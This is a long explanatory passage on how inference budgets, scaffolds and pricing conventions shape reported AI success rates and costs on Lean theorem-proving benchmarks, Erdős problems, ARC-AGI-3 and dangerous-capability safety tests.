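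The few hundred dollars is the cost per solved Erdős problem, counting only successful searches. To compare versions of their agent, the researchers ran each one many times on the nine problems the agent had already solved. For the simplest version, they made 100 attempts at each problem and sorted them into groups of up to ten, treating the attempts in a group as if they had run in parallel. When a group succeeded, they added up the cost of all its attempts until the first proof appeared. The figure therefore includes the other attempts in a successful group, but not the groups in which every attempt failed.

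It also excludes the other 344 statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues say so, and they call the search for tractable problems "a significant computational investment", but they do not quantify it. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or $11,800 per solved statement. The true figure is probably higher, because the agent worked for 3,000 sessions before giving up on a statement, and most successes presumably needed fewer.

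The agent could also call AlphaProof, a separate theorem-proving system. The comparison excludes AlphaProof's cost of about $60 per problem, but including that cost would not change which version did best.

More surprisingly, the simplest version also solved all nine problems. With the same main model, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simplest version on two of the problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

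According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine solved statements come from seven problems, and the agent settled only four of those problems beyond doubt. For others, it solved some parts or a variant, or the answer depended on how one reads a word such as "density". On the $300 assumption, the cost averages about $26,500 for each of the four settled problems.

### What the rules of a test leave out

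A model that has to write its proof in Lean can fail even when its mathematics is right. One model's proof on the unit distance problem ran to 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. At ten tokens per line and $50 per million tokens, writing those lines once would cost $600. A model that rediscovered this proof during Bloom and Adamczewski's test could have used up its budget before finishing the Lean file, which would have counted as a failure.

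So the two solutions out of 68 are a minimum for the mathematics Astra could do with $300. First Proof's human referees could credit an ordinary written argument, but relying on referees makes each new test expensive and partly a matter of judgment.

The $300 spending cap also makes the results understate ability, because Astra's later solutions of #1, #548 and #571 each cost more than that. The 72-hour limit hardly mattered, because most of Astra's successful runs cost roughly $10 to $17 per hour of work, and at that rate $300 would last about a day.

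On October 29, Epoch AI's list of solutions for *FrontierMath Erdős* covered 17 of the 68 conjectures, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's October release. Five of the 17 were Astra's, and other systems or people had solved the other 12 in about two months. The people and companies behind those 12 could use any budget and any number of attempts, so the total isn't a 25% success rate under the original rules. OpenAI's model was also stronger than Astra, and an ordinary written proof was enough for many of the results in its release. Still, by the end of October the 3% was already a poor guide to what AI could do.

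The choice of problems probably affects a success rate more than anything else. Google DeepMind's agent solved 2.5% of the Erdős statements and 9% of the OEIS conjectures. The Erdős list consisted of problems that volunteers had chosen to write in Lean. For the OEIS list, the researchers asked Gemini to choose conjectures that were interesting but not famous, and that were "good candidates for automated theorem-proving", according to Adamczewski. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the OEIS conjectures, so the 9% rate depends a good deal on the kind of question he likes to ask.

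A fixed list of problems can at least show progress. The best model in Adamczewski's August test solved 30% of the same 492 OEIS conjectures with a cap of $50, up from 9% for DeepMind's agent in May. The agents were different and some Lean statements may contain mistakes, but the problems had not become easier to state or prove.

DeepMind's agent solved 2.5% of its Erdős statements and Astra solved 3% of Bloom's, but these similar rates don't show that the two are equally good, because Bloom had left out the obscure problems. He estimated that by August, only three to five of the dozens of Erdős problems AI had solved were of the caliber of those on his list. Erdős problem 138 is on both lists, in different versions. DeepMind's agent proved a variant about the differences between successive terms of a sequence, while Bloom chose a question about the sequence's overall growth, which Astra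 did not solve.

Before the second batch, First Proof's organizers had contributors try their problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes, and dropped two candidates for which the models found a quick route through published work. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems. This screening made the test harder for similar models, while the eight-page limit on the human proof excluded problems that need a long argument.

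The same model can therefore look weak or strong depending on the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Bloom's conjectures and passed 70% of First Proof's third batch less than two months later. The first test used a pre-release version and required proofs in Lean. But the larger difference is probably that a mathematician had already solved each First Proof problem in at most twelve pages, while many specialists had tried and failed to solve most of Bloom's.

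## Experiments that change the amount of compute

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 3% and 70% came from tests with different problems, proof rules and spending limits, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the limits. To isolate the effect of spending, a researcher can run one model in one scaffold on the same problems at several budgets, then plot the success rate against the budget. Epoch AI's pricing mistake produced two points on such a curve for Astra, and an experiment designed for this purpose can produce many more.

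One way to draw the curve is to make separate runs at each budget. Another, which takes less compute, is to let every run continue to the largest budget and record when it succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in computer security, favors the second method because it compares each run with a shortened version of itself. METR cautions that the two methods can give different results because, as Adamczewski noted, agents that know their budget may plan around it.

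A curve also makes the choice of unit less important. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives agents 100 million tokens per task and counts cached input in full. In a long run, the total grows in proportion to the number of uncached tokens, so leaving out the cached tokens would move the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape.

### From o1 to ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI published a curve of this kind in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics contest for American high-school students, o1's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, as *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* recounts. o1's successor, o3, then scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that earlier models had mostly failed to solve, at well over $1,000 per puzzle. About a year later, GPT-5.2 needed about $12 per puzzle, though much of that drop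 came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. When the benchmark was released, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six settings of reasoning effort, and it covers two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own system for preserving earlier reasoning and compressing long histories.

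| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's own context system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning mostly made the test cheaper, probably because a model that thinks longer before each move makes fewer moves and rereads the history of the game fewer times. The effort setting is therefore a poor substitute for a budget. The scaffold mattered even more. At maximum effort, OpenAI's system raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third, so a curve of success against spending applies only to a model in a particular scaffold.

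### What a logarithmic curve implies

When accuracy rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of spending,

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(budget)

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose an invented system solves 20% of a set of problems at $10 each and b is 10. It solves 30% at $100, 40% at $1,000 and 50% at $10,000. The first gain of ten points costs an extra $90 per problem and the third costs an extra $9,000.

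Under the same formula, some errors matter little. If we knew the curve for OpenAI's model on problems like the unit distance conjecture, a tenfold error in Rybin's cost estimate would shift our view of the model by only one step. A tenfold fall in prices likewise raises what $10 can buy by one step, from 20% to 30%.

The straight line comes largely from the mix of problems. When attempts at a single problem are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds stays near zero at first, rises from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold, and then levels off. If the difficulty of a test's problems is spread evenly over many powers of ten, these S-shaped curves add up to a nearly straight line. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found such a spread in security and software tasks. The fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose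 with the time the task would take a skilled person, so each larger budget let agents complete some longer tasks.

How much scores rise with extra compute depends on the mix of problems. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five sets of problems, with ten runs per problem. On FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. Their sample had only 12 problems, so this gain is equivalent to solving about one and a half more. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points.

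A curve can also flatten because a model stops producing new ideas. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. Of the FrontierMath runs that still failed, about 86% ended in repetition and 14% ran out of tokens. Spending more would not have helped most of them without some way to push the model to a new approach.

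### One simple loop at many budgets

Moalla and colleagues built their scaffold, h1, to supply that push. A model edits a Lean file, which Lean compiles after every edit, returning any errors. The model can also search Lean's mathematical library and test fragments of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, another call to a language model condenses the attempt into verified progress, lessons and useful earlier results, and the first model continues from there. The scaffold includes no instructions for dividing up the problem. The loop ends when the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out.

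One test has 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled. Each model had one run to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

| Model | Spending per problem | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cap below $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 cap | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 cap | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cap below $9 | 66 |
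| GPT-5.6 Sol | Best result reported | 78 |

Raising Gemini's cap from $25 to $150 per problem increased the number solved by about a tenth. With the $25 cap, the whole test cost at most $2,500, or $38 per solved problem. The higher cap allowed up to $125 more on each of the 34 problems left, and Gemini solved seven of them. If the 27 that remained unsolved used the full $125, the seven new solutions cost an average of about $480 to $610 each.

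A test on 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam shows a similar rise. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 11 within four hours each, at $8.97 per solve, and 14 without a time limit, at $26.38 per solve. By subtraction, the three additional proofs cost about $90 each. The longest accepted run in the study took 95 hours of working time, and one accepted run went through 1,123 rounds of failure and summary.

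A larger budget helps only if the scaffold keeps the model working. On 100 hard algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 63 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, where it could stop on its own. It proved 73 when h1's instructions and Lean tools were added, and 83 in h1. The instructions matter most on open problems, where models tend to give up because the problems are unsolved. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to give up, beat six attempts with one-line instructions, although every attempt had the same $150 cap.

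Experiments that hold the budget constant also need to hold the scaffold constant. With the same small Gemini model and $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 undergraduate competition problems, while AxProverBase, an earlier simple loop, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback, so most of its budget went to output.

These curves describe problems with known solutions, some of which the models may have seen in training. The success rate can be much lower when no solution is known, as with the 236 open problems, of which eight were solved.

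### Longer runs, more attempts or more agents

A laboratory with more money can let one model reason for longer, run more independent attempts, or have several agents work together. Parallel attempts finish sooner than one long run but use compute less efficiently, according to lecture slides on reasoning models (Stanford CS224R, 2026).

Results on the unit distance problem fit this account. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with varying amounts of compute. Rybin compared the resulting curve with what repeated short attempts would achieve, and found that the same increase in compute helped more when it went to longer reasoning. This is only one problem, though, and OpenAI studied it because its model had already solved it.

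Moalla and colleagues tested the same choice with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the five Erdős problems where single attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $138 per attempt. Groups of three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. At larger budgets, repeated attempts did better than a single one. In long runs on competition problems, h1 did better when it summarized its progress every ten turns rather than every 200, even though rereading a long history is cheap.

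In McFadyen and colleagues' study, one run of 10 million tokens did about as well on FrontierMath as ten runs of a million each, solving 62.5% of the problems compared with 65.3%. When the total was much smaller, one long run did better, because a tenth of the tokens was too little for any single run to make progress. Three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs even at the full 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions often need the right fact or idea more than a long calculation, splitting the tokens raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%.

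Those scores count a problem as solved if any of the ten answers is right, so they overstate the benefit of repeated attempts when nobody can tell which answer is right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the difficulty of picking the right answer limits the practical gain from parallel attempts. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from contest mathematics, in which an earlier system ran many attempts and had a model grade them. On 28 of 30 problems, the system produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row, but most of those proofs were completely wrong.

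Their own system, Momus, makes only about four attempts at a time. When the attempts stall, it extracts the doubtful steps and tries to prove or disprove each one separately. It scored 87.6% on the 30 problems at about $9 per problem, while a massively parallel system from DeepSeek scored 61.9% at up to $3,000 per problem. The two systems used different models, so method does not explain the whole gap. But when Momus used the same model as the earlier self-grading system, it scored more than twice as high on about a tenth of the budget.

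In Lean, a program can identify a correct proof at almost no cost, so repeated attempts help more there than in fields without a reliable checker. Checkers in machine-learning research are only partly reliable. *MLS-Bench* (2026) scores proposed improvements to learning methods on some settings that the agent can see and others that it can't. With extra compute, an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best of many proposals, overfit to the visible settings. Scores on those settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden settings fell.

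There is less evidence on cooperating agents. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with several systems that give agents separate roles. One of these, Google DeepMind's full AlphaProof Nexus, combines parallel provers with models that rate their ideas. On the five Erdős problems, it had a success rate of 76% and cost $317 per success, while a single h1 attempt with the same language model had a success rate of 82.5% and cost $121 per success. However, the DeepMind system also solved a sixth problem that h1 failed to solve in sixteen attempts.

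On the 23 exam theorems, MerLean, which also assigns its agents roles in advance, proved ten using Claude Opus 4.7. With the same model, h1 proved nine, at about a third of the cost per solve. Switching h1 to the next version, Opus 4.8, raised its total to 13, a gain of four theorems, compared with the one that MerLean's organization of agents added over h1's.

We can't tell from these results what OpenAI gained by going from about 100 agents on the Euler problem to 10,000 on Navier–Stokes, because the problem, the prompts and the model changed too. No published experiment seems to vary only the number of cooperating agents on a research problem. Moalla and colleagues accept that projects too large for one model's context need agents that share results, at least to finish in reasonable time. Longer runs, repeated runs and cooperation can partly replace one another, but how much of one is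 needed to replace another depends on the problem, the budget and the checker.

### A weaker model with a larger budget

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved 66 of the 100 settled conjectures in h1, but Gemini needed a $25 cap and Sol needed less than $9. The score alone does not show which model produced it. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, came within two problems of that score.

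OpenAI's Noam Brown said that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the unit distance conjecture, as an unreleased OpenAI model had, if given enough compute and a suitable scaffold, according to the summary of No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). If so, the disproof does not by itself show that the unreleased model was better than GPT-5.5, because it may only have needed less compute or scaffolding.

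In AISI's security tests, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of progress.

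However, spending more can't always make up the difference between models. On the 100 algebra problems, Gemini solved 81 at $113 per problem and Sol solved 90 at $38. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved on FrontierMath mainly by solving problems that older ones could not and by succeeding more often, but did not clearly use fewer tokens. Runs with larger budgets would be needed to find out whether the models that Astra beat on Bloom's two easiest conjectures would have caught up with $3,000 instead of $300, or failed at any price.

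### The budget for a safety test

Brown also applied this to safety policy. AI companies promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if they find any. Many of these policies date from around the time of ChatGPT, when extra inference compute improved results little. Brown said on the podcast that a current model can do more with $10,000 than with $10, and more still with $10 million. "At what budget should you evaluate these models?" he asked. He said that existing policies don't really answer this, though some do better than others. In the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that companies publish curves of performance against compute and revise their policies to cover realistic heavy use.

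Signal to Noise, a newsletter, quotes Brown's estimate that measuring what a model can do with $1 million of inference might cost billions of dollars per release. Two dozen attempts at each of 200 problems, at $1 million per attempt, would cost $4.8 billion. Time is also a constraint, because a model that can work productively for weeks takes weeks to test, and companies may release its successor before the test is finished.

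Brown suggests measuring the slope at affordable budgets and extending the line to larger ones. AISI is working on forecasts of this kind, but lists whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones as an open question. Such forecasts can fail badly when success requires a long chain of steps. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on a computer network, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens. At smaller budgets, the curve of completed attacks would have been flat at zero, and extending it would have led to the prediction that the models were harmless. AISI also counts the steps completed, which gives some earlier warning.

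OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with parallel compute. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra compute could materially change the risk. This is a reasonable way to save money if OpenAI can judge in advance where extra compute matters. The missing curves of performance against compute would show where it does.

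*OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a critical post written after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, examined a chart on which GPT-5.5's score began to level off soon after 100,000 output tokens, while Sol's was still rising at the test's token limit. The post suggested that Sol would have matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 with a larger token budget. It also repeated a suspicion that small budgets let a company make a model look harmless enough to release. The shape of the curve supports the first claim but is not evidence of anyone's motive.

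The right budget also depends on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues argue for testing with both large and small budgets, to learn what a well-funded group could do and what almost anyone could. As token prices fall after release, an attack that only a government could afford when the company ran its tests can become affordable for a criminal gang using the same model.

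## How one run can be given several prices

Researchers usually set spending caps in dollars at list price, but the same work can have several prices. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite the main theorems of seven research papers in Lean. They paid about $1,200 for six months of a subscription, but the tokens they used would have cost $13,681 at list price.

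The price also depends on which tokens are counted. The models wrote 49.7 million tokens and read 14.7 billion cached ones. At $25 per million, the output alone comes to about $1,240. An outsider would get that figure if they knew only the number of output tokens, as is the case for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Without the discount for cached tokens, reading them would have cost about $73,500.

Software can also overstate a run's price by counting the same message more than once. The usage logs for the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, one of the seven papers, held 8,514 records of only 3,804 messages. Pricing every record would have given $1,141 instead of $438.

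The price also depends on how much of the argument one formalizes. Formalizing the disproof of the unit distance conjecture cost $2,481 at list price, more than the rumored $1,000 for finding it. The 14,831-line formalization still assumes two known theorems without proving them in Lean.

### Borrowing another model's price list

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices to calculate its figure of $2,000 for ten results because Astra was not yet on sale. Sol then cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the launch rates that Moalla and colleagues list. OpenAI had just cut the prices of two smaller models on July 30 but did not change Sol's. About a month later, Astra went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

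Astra's input therefore costs twice as much as Sol's did, and its output 1.67 times as much. The ratio for a whole run depends on its mix of input and output. Epoch AI's pricing mistake in the test on Bloom's conjectures gives a measured ratio of 1.8 to 1.9. With a similar mix, the $2,000 becomes about $3,600 to $3,800.

"Sol rates" have also changed since then. The table shows what the same tokens would cost under several price lists. The lower end of each range is the cost if OpenAI's $2,000 was all for output tokens, and the upper end is the cost if it was all for input tokens.

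| Price list | Input and output, per million tokens | Price of the ten results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol at launch | $5 and $30 | $2,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later rate | $4 and $20 | $1,330 to $1,600 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $670 to $800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | $10 and $50 | $3,330 to $4,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, half-price modes | $5 and $25 | $1,670 to $2,000 |

The later Sol rates come from OpenAI's rate card. CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending, calls the $4 and $20 rates promotional and reports that OpenAI's Batch and Flex service modes halve Astra's prices. GPT-6 Sol came out on September 22, according to a pricing guide from Yotta Labs (2026). Someone who read OpenAI's sentence in October and looked up "Sol" could have found prices a third as high as those OpenAI meant.

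The $2,000 is not what the work would have cost with Sol, either. OpenAI trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens, so Sol might have needed more tokens or failed.

### What the computation costs the company

List price is usually higher than what the computation costs the company that runs the model. In DeepSeek's disclosure, list price was more than six times the cost. The best public estimate for OpenAI comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which is based on press reports and company statements. Between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference compute, or 67 cents per dollar of revenue.

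People who paid nothing used 40% to 50% of that compute, so serving the paying customers cost only about 33 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue.

These ratios give a rough idea of what the Navier–Stokes run cost OpenAI. The output was worth $6.5 million at Astra's list price. At 33 to 67 cents per dollar, the computation would have cost $2.1 million to $4.4 million, and at DeepSeek's ratio it would have cost $1 million. Binder's estimate of $2.7 million, which is based on the number of operations, falls within this range. The calculation is rough because OpenAI's revenue comes from subscriptions as well as from tokens sold at list price, and its costs and prices have changed since 2025.

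A company's cost also depends partly on which expenses are counted. Staff, marketing and administration added about $1.7 billion to OpenAI's $4 billion of compute, bringing the total close to its revenue. If a research run uses chips that would otherwise serve paying customers, the company also loses what those customers would have paid.

Heavy users of a subscription can pay less than the provider spends to serve them. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about 9 cents for every dollar of tokens at list price. If Anthropic's computation costs 33 cents per dollar of list price, the company spent around $4,500 to serve them, while they paid $1,200. It can afford this if most subscribers use much less than they pay for. A cost per result based on subscription fees may therefore be lower than the cost of producing the result.

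### Whether to count training

The usual reason for leaving out the cost of training is that one model serves many uses. Trying an existing model on another problem requires no further training, so the training cost doesn't help much in predicting what the next result will cost.

Sharing the development cost among all uses also makes each share fairly small. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. That is 83 cents for each dollar of the $6 billion in revenue from the four months after the release. If the same ratio applied to the ten results, it would add about $1,700 to the $2,000, which is less than the difference made by the choice of price list.

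The 83-cent figure depends on which costs one assigns to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues see no clean way to assign them, since earlier reasoning models and failed experiments also contributed to it. In all of 2025, OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and had about $13 billion in revenue, which is about $1.15 of research spending per dollar of revenue.

There are still good reasons to count training. Its cost can be spread across uses only if there are enough of them, and a model may not stay in service long. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months, and in that time the company earned about $2 billion after paying for inference, less than half of the $5 billion. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had no customers during the run, and OpenAI was still training it. Charging the whole training cost to one proof would be unreasonable, since the model later produced hundreds of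 other results, but nobody could have known the right share at the time.

The other argument is that training can replace inference. A developer can train a model for longer so that it needs less reasoning on each problem. This lowers the cost per result, which doesn't include the extra training. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, the training that teaches models to reason. Epoch AI considers the data behind this estimate thin. Whatever the true ratio, a comparison of inference costs favors the model with more training.

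Parashar and Bhandarkar (2026), in *KACE*, give a small example of work that moves into preparation. They had a strong model study a weaker model's mistakes on practice problems and write notes for the weaker model to use. On one set of contest problems, the weaker model with these notes beat a method that takes the most common of five answers, and it needed 3.41 calls per problem instead of 5. That count leaves out the work of preparing the notes. Preparation is usually excluded because it will be spread over many later uses, but that reason applies much less here, since notes from one contest did not help on another test.

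An estimate of what an existing model's next proof will cost can reasonably exclude training, but an estimate of what a newcomer would have to spend to get the same ability should include it.

### Problems tried and problems solved

PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, each stated in Lean. Many developers of proof-writing systems publish a score and a cost for the benchmark. Moalla and colleagues found that developers follow different conventions for these costs.

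Goedel-Architect reports totals for a whole campaign, such as $985.67, which comes to $1.47 per problem tried. The $44.60 figure for another system, Humanfia, is also per problem tried. The first three published figures for Aleph Prover are per problem solved. The fourth, $73.98, is per problem but leaves out attempts made before some of the Lean statements were corrected.

The convention matters most when many attempts fail. In its first result, Aleph solved 500 of 660 problems at $23 each, with a cap of $100 per problem. If the $23 covers only successful runs and each of the 160 failures used its full $100, the total cost was $27,500, or $42 per problem tried and $55 per problem solved.

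Even the cost per problem tried can have two values, as in Moalla and colleagues' result. With GPT-5.5, their scaffold h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems at an average of $9.17 per problem tried, or $6,162 in all. They then ran eight more attempts on each of the two unsolved problems. Seven attempts succeeded on the problem whose Lean statement had contained a mistake during the first campaign, and one succeeded on the other.

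The 16 attempts cost $7,938.75. But a laboratory that ran eight copies side by side could stop the rest as soon as one succeeded. To estimate the cost in that case, Moalla and colleagues charged each copy no more than the cheapest successful copy had spent:

cost for one problem = min(c₁, s) + min(c₂, s) + … + min(c₈, s)

Here c₁ to c₈ are the amounts the eight copies spent, and s is the smallest amount spent by a copy that found a proof. If the cheapest success cost $500, for example, a copy that spent $800 counts as $500 and a copy that failed after $300 counts as $300. Under this rule, the two problems together cost $5,839.36.

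| Treatment of the eight copies | Calculation | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all when one succeeds | ($6,162 + $5,839) ÷ 672 | $17.86 |
| Let all finish | ($6,162 + $7,939) ÷ 672 | $20.98 |

Moalla and colleagues give the second figure as $20.99, presumably because they started from an unrounded average. The first figure assumes that all copies spend money at the same rate. In practice, the first copy to finish might not be the cheapest, and the others would then have spent different amounts when they stopped.

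The extra attempts on two problems cost nearly as much as the whole first campaign, or more, depending on how the costs are counted. Those two proofs cost roughly $2,900 to $4,000 each, compared with about $9 for each of the others, so the average of $17.86 is a poor guide to the cost of either kind of problem. It is good enough for a comparison with Aleph, which also solved 672 problems but at about $74 each, because an average of $20.99 would lead to the same conclusion.

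Other choices change the cost much more. h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 competition within four attempts. Moalla and colleagues calculated a cost of $105.82 per problem when they counted all the attempts, and $29.01 when they allowed six attempts but counted only the successful ones.

Outsiders' estimates can be even further apart. Hilbert is a system that combines Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a smaller model that writes Lean. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues put its cost at $39 per problem, while Moalla and colleagues cite an estimate of $244. For the lower estimate, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues started from 24.4 million tokens per solved problem, priced the 64% they assigned to Gemini at $2.50 per million, and left out the smaller model's share. The higher estimate equals 24.4 million tokens at $10 per million, so whoever made it may have priced every token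 at that rate.

Priced at $39, Hilbert looks slightly cheaper than Humanfia, but at $244 it is by far the most expensive system in Moalla and colleagues' comparison. Neither figure measures the cost of the run behind Hilbert's best-known score, because its developers did not track that run's compute.

### From chip time to dollars

Some developers report chip time instead of money. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved 581 PutnamBench problems with a budget of 10 GPU-days per problem on Nvidia's H20 chip. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues converted this using a rent of $0.70 per GPU-hour:

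10 days × 24 hours × $0.70 = $168

(They round it to $169 in one place.) The cost is proportional to the hourly rent. The same 240 hours would cost $480 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, and $720 at the $3 an hour that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues use for another Nvidia chip, the H200. But a more powerful chip would need fewer hours, so the calculation has to use the rent for the chip that the run used.

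When developers report only tokens, converting them to a cost also requires a speed, which outsiders usually have to guess. An older model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, made 1,024 attempts per problem at an average of 6,752 tokens each, or 6.9 million tokens per problem. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues assumed that eight H200s would generate a combined 2,500 tokens a second. At that speed, each problem takes about 46 minutes, or 6.1 GPU-hours, and costs $18. At 10,000 tokens a second, it would cost less than $5.

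Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare these estimates with about $5 per problem for their own system, Theo, which proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench. But the $5 is a share of a subscription, while the other figures are rents or list prices. At list price, Theo cost $29 per problem, which is still less than Seed-Prover's $168 or the $54 for Aleph's second result, but about three times h1's cost per problem when it solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems.

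### Prices at different dates

The median list price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). A given piece of work did not necessarily become 60 times cheaper, because reasoning models generate far more tokens than their predecessors did, and few people would use a median-priced model to work on an open conjecture.

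Epoch AI compared the cost of the same score for two OpenAI models, which both solved about 27% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

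In *The Price of Progress* (2025, revised March 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found the same range with more data. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score on science questions and contest mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On the science questions, the yearly fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest.

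Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, which include better training data and model designs. The rest came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition, neither of which makes a system better at research. Similarly, when the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens fell from $30 to $20, a run that used a fixed number of them became a third cheaper with no change in what the model did.

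Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and best models on these benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The first system to reach a result may therefore cost much more to run than later systems that reach it. If announced costs rise from one year to the next, the problems may be harder, or the companies may be using more expensive models.

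These rates come from benchmarks, and the rate for open research problems could be different. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere, so benchmarks could exaggerate the fall in cost. But even the slower end of the range matters within a year. Astra's expected cost on Bloom's conjectures in 2026 was about $10,000 per solution. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 in a year, a system with the same success rate would need only $1,000 to $2,000 per solution in 2027. The $10,000 figure would then reflect the prices and models of 2026 as much as the difficulty of the conjectures.

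## Agents doing machine-learning research: spending and results

A model can produce a proof mostly by reading and writing text, so tokens account for most of the computing cost. Machine-learning research also needs experiments, because nobody can reliably predict from a training method's description how well it will work. Testing a new method means training models with it and comparing them with models trained the usual way. The comparison has to be repeated, since two runs of the same method can end with different scores.

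### Reasoning and experiments

An agent doing machine-learning research needs a reasoning budget for tokens and an experiment budget for the chips that train and test models. If an agent writes 10 million tokens at $30 per million and uses 3,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, the usual rent for an H100 according to Epoch AI, the tokens cost $300 and the experiments cost $6,000. A company that reported only the token cost would leave out 95% of the total.

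Experiments can cost far more than this. The OpenRSI project, which is building a test for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per run, or about $12,000 to $42,000. Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, and few organizations can afford a test at full scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the low end of both ranges, that is 86 million GPU-hours, or about $170 million.

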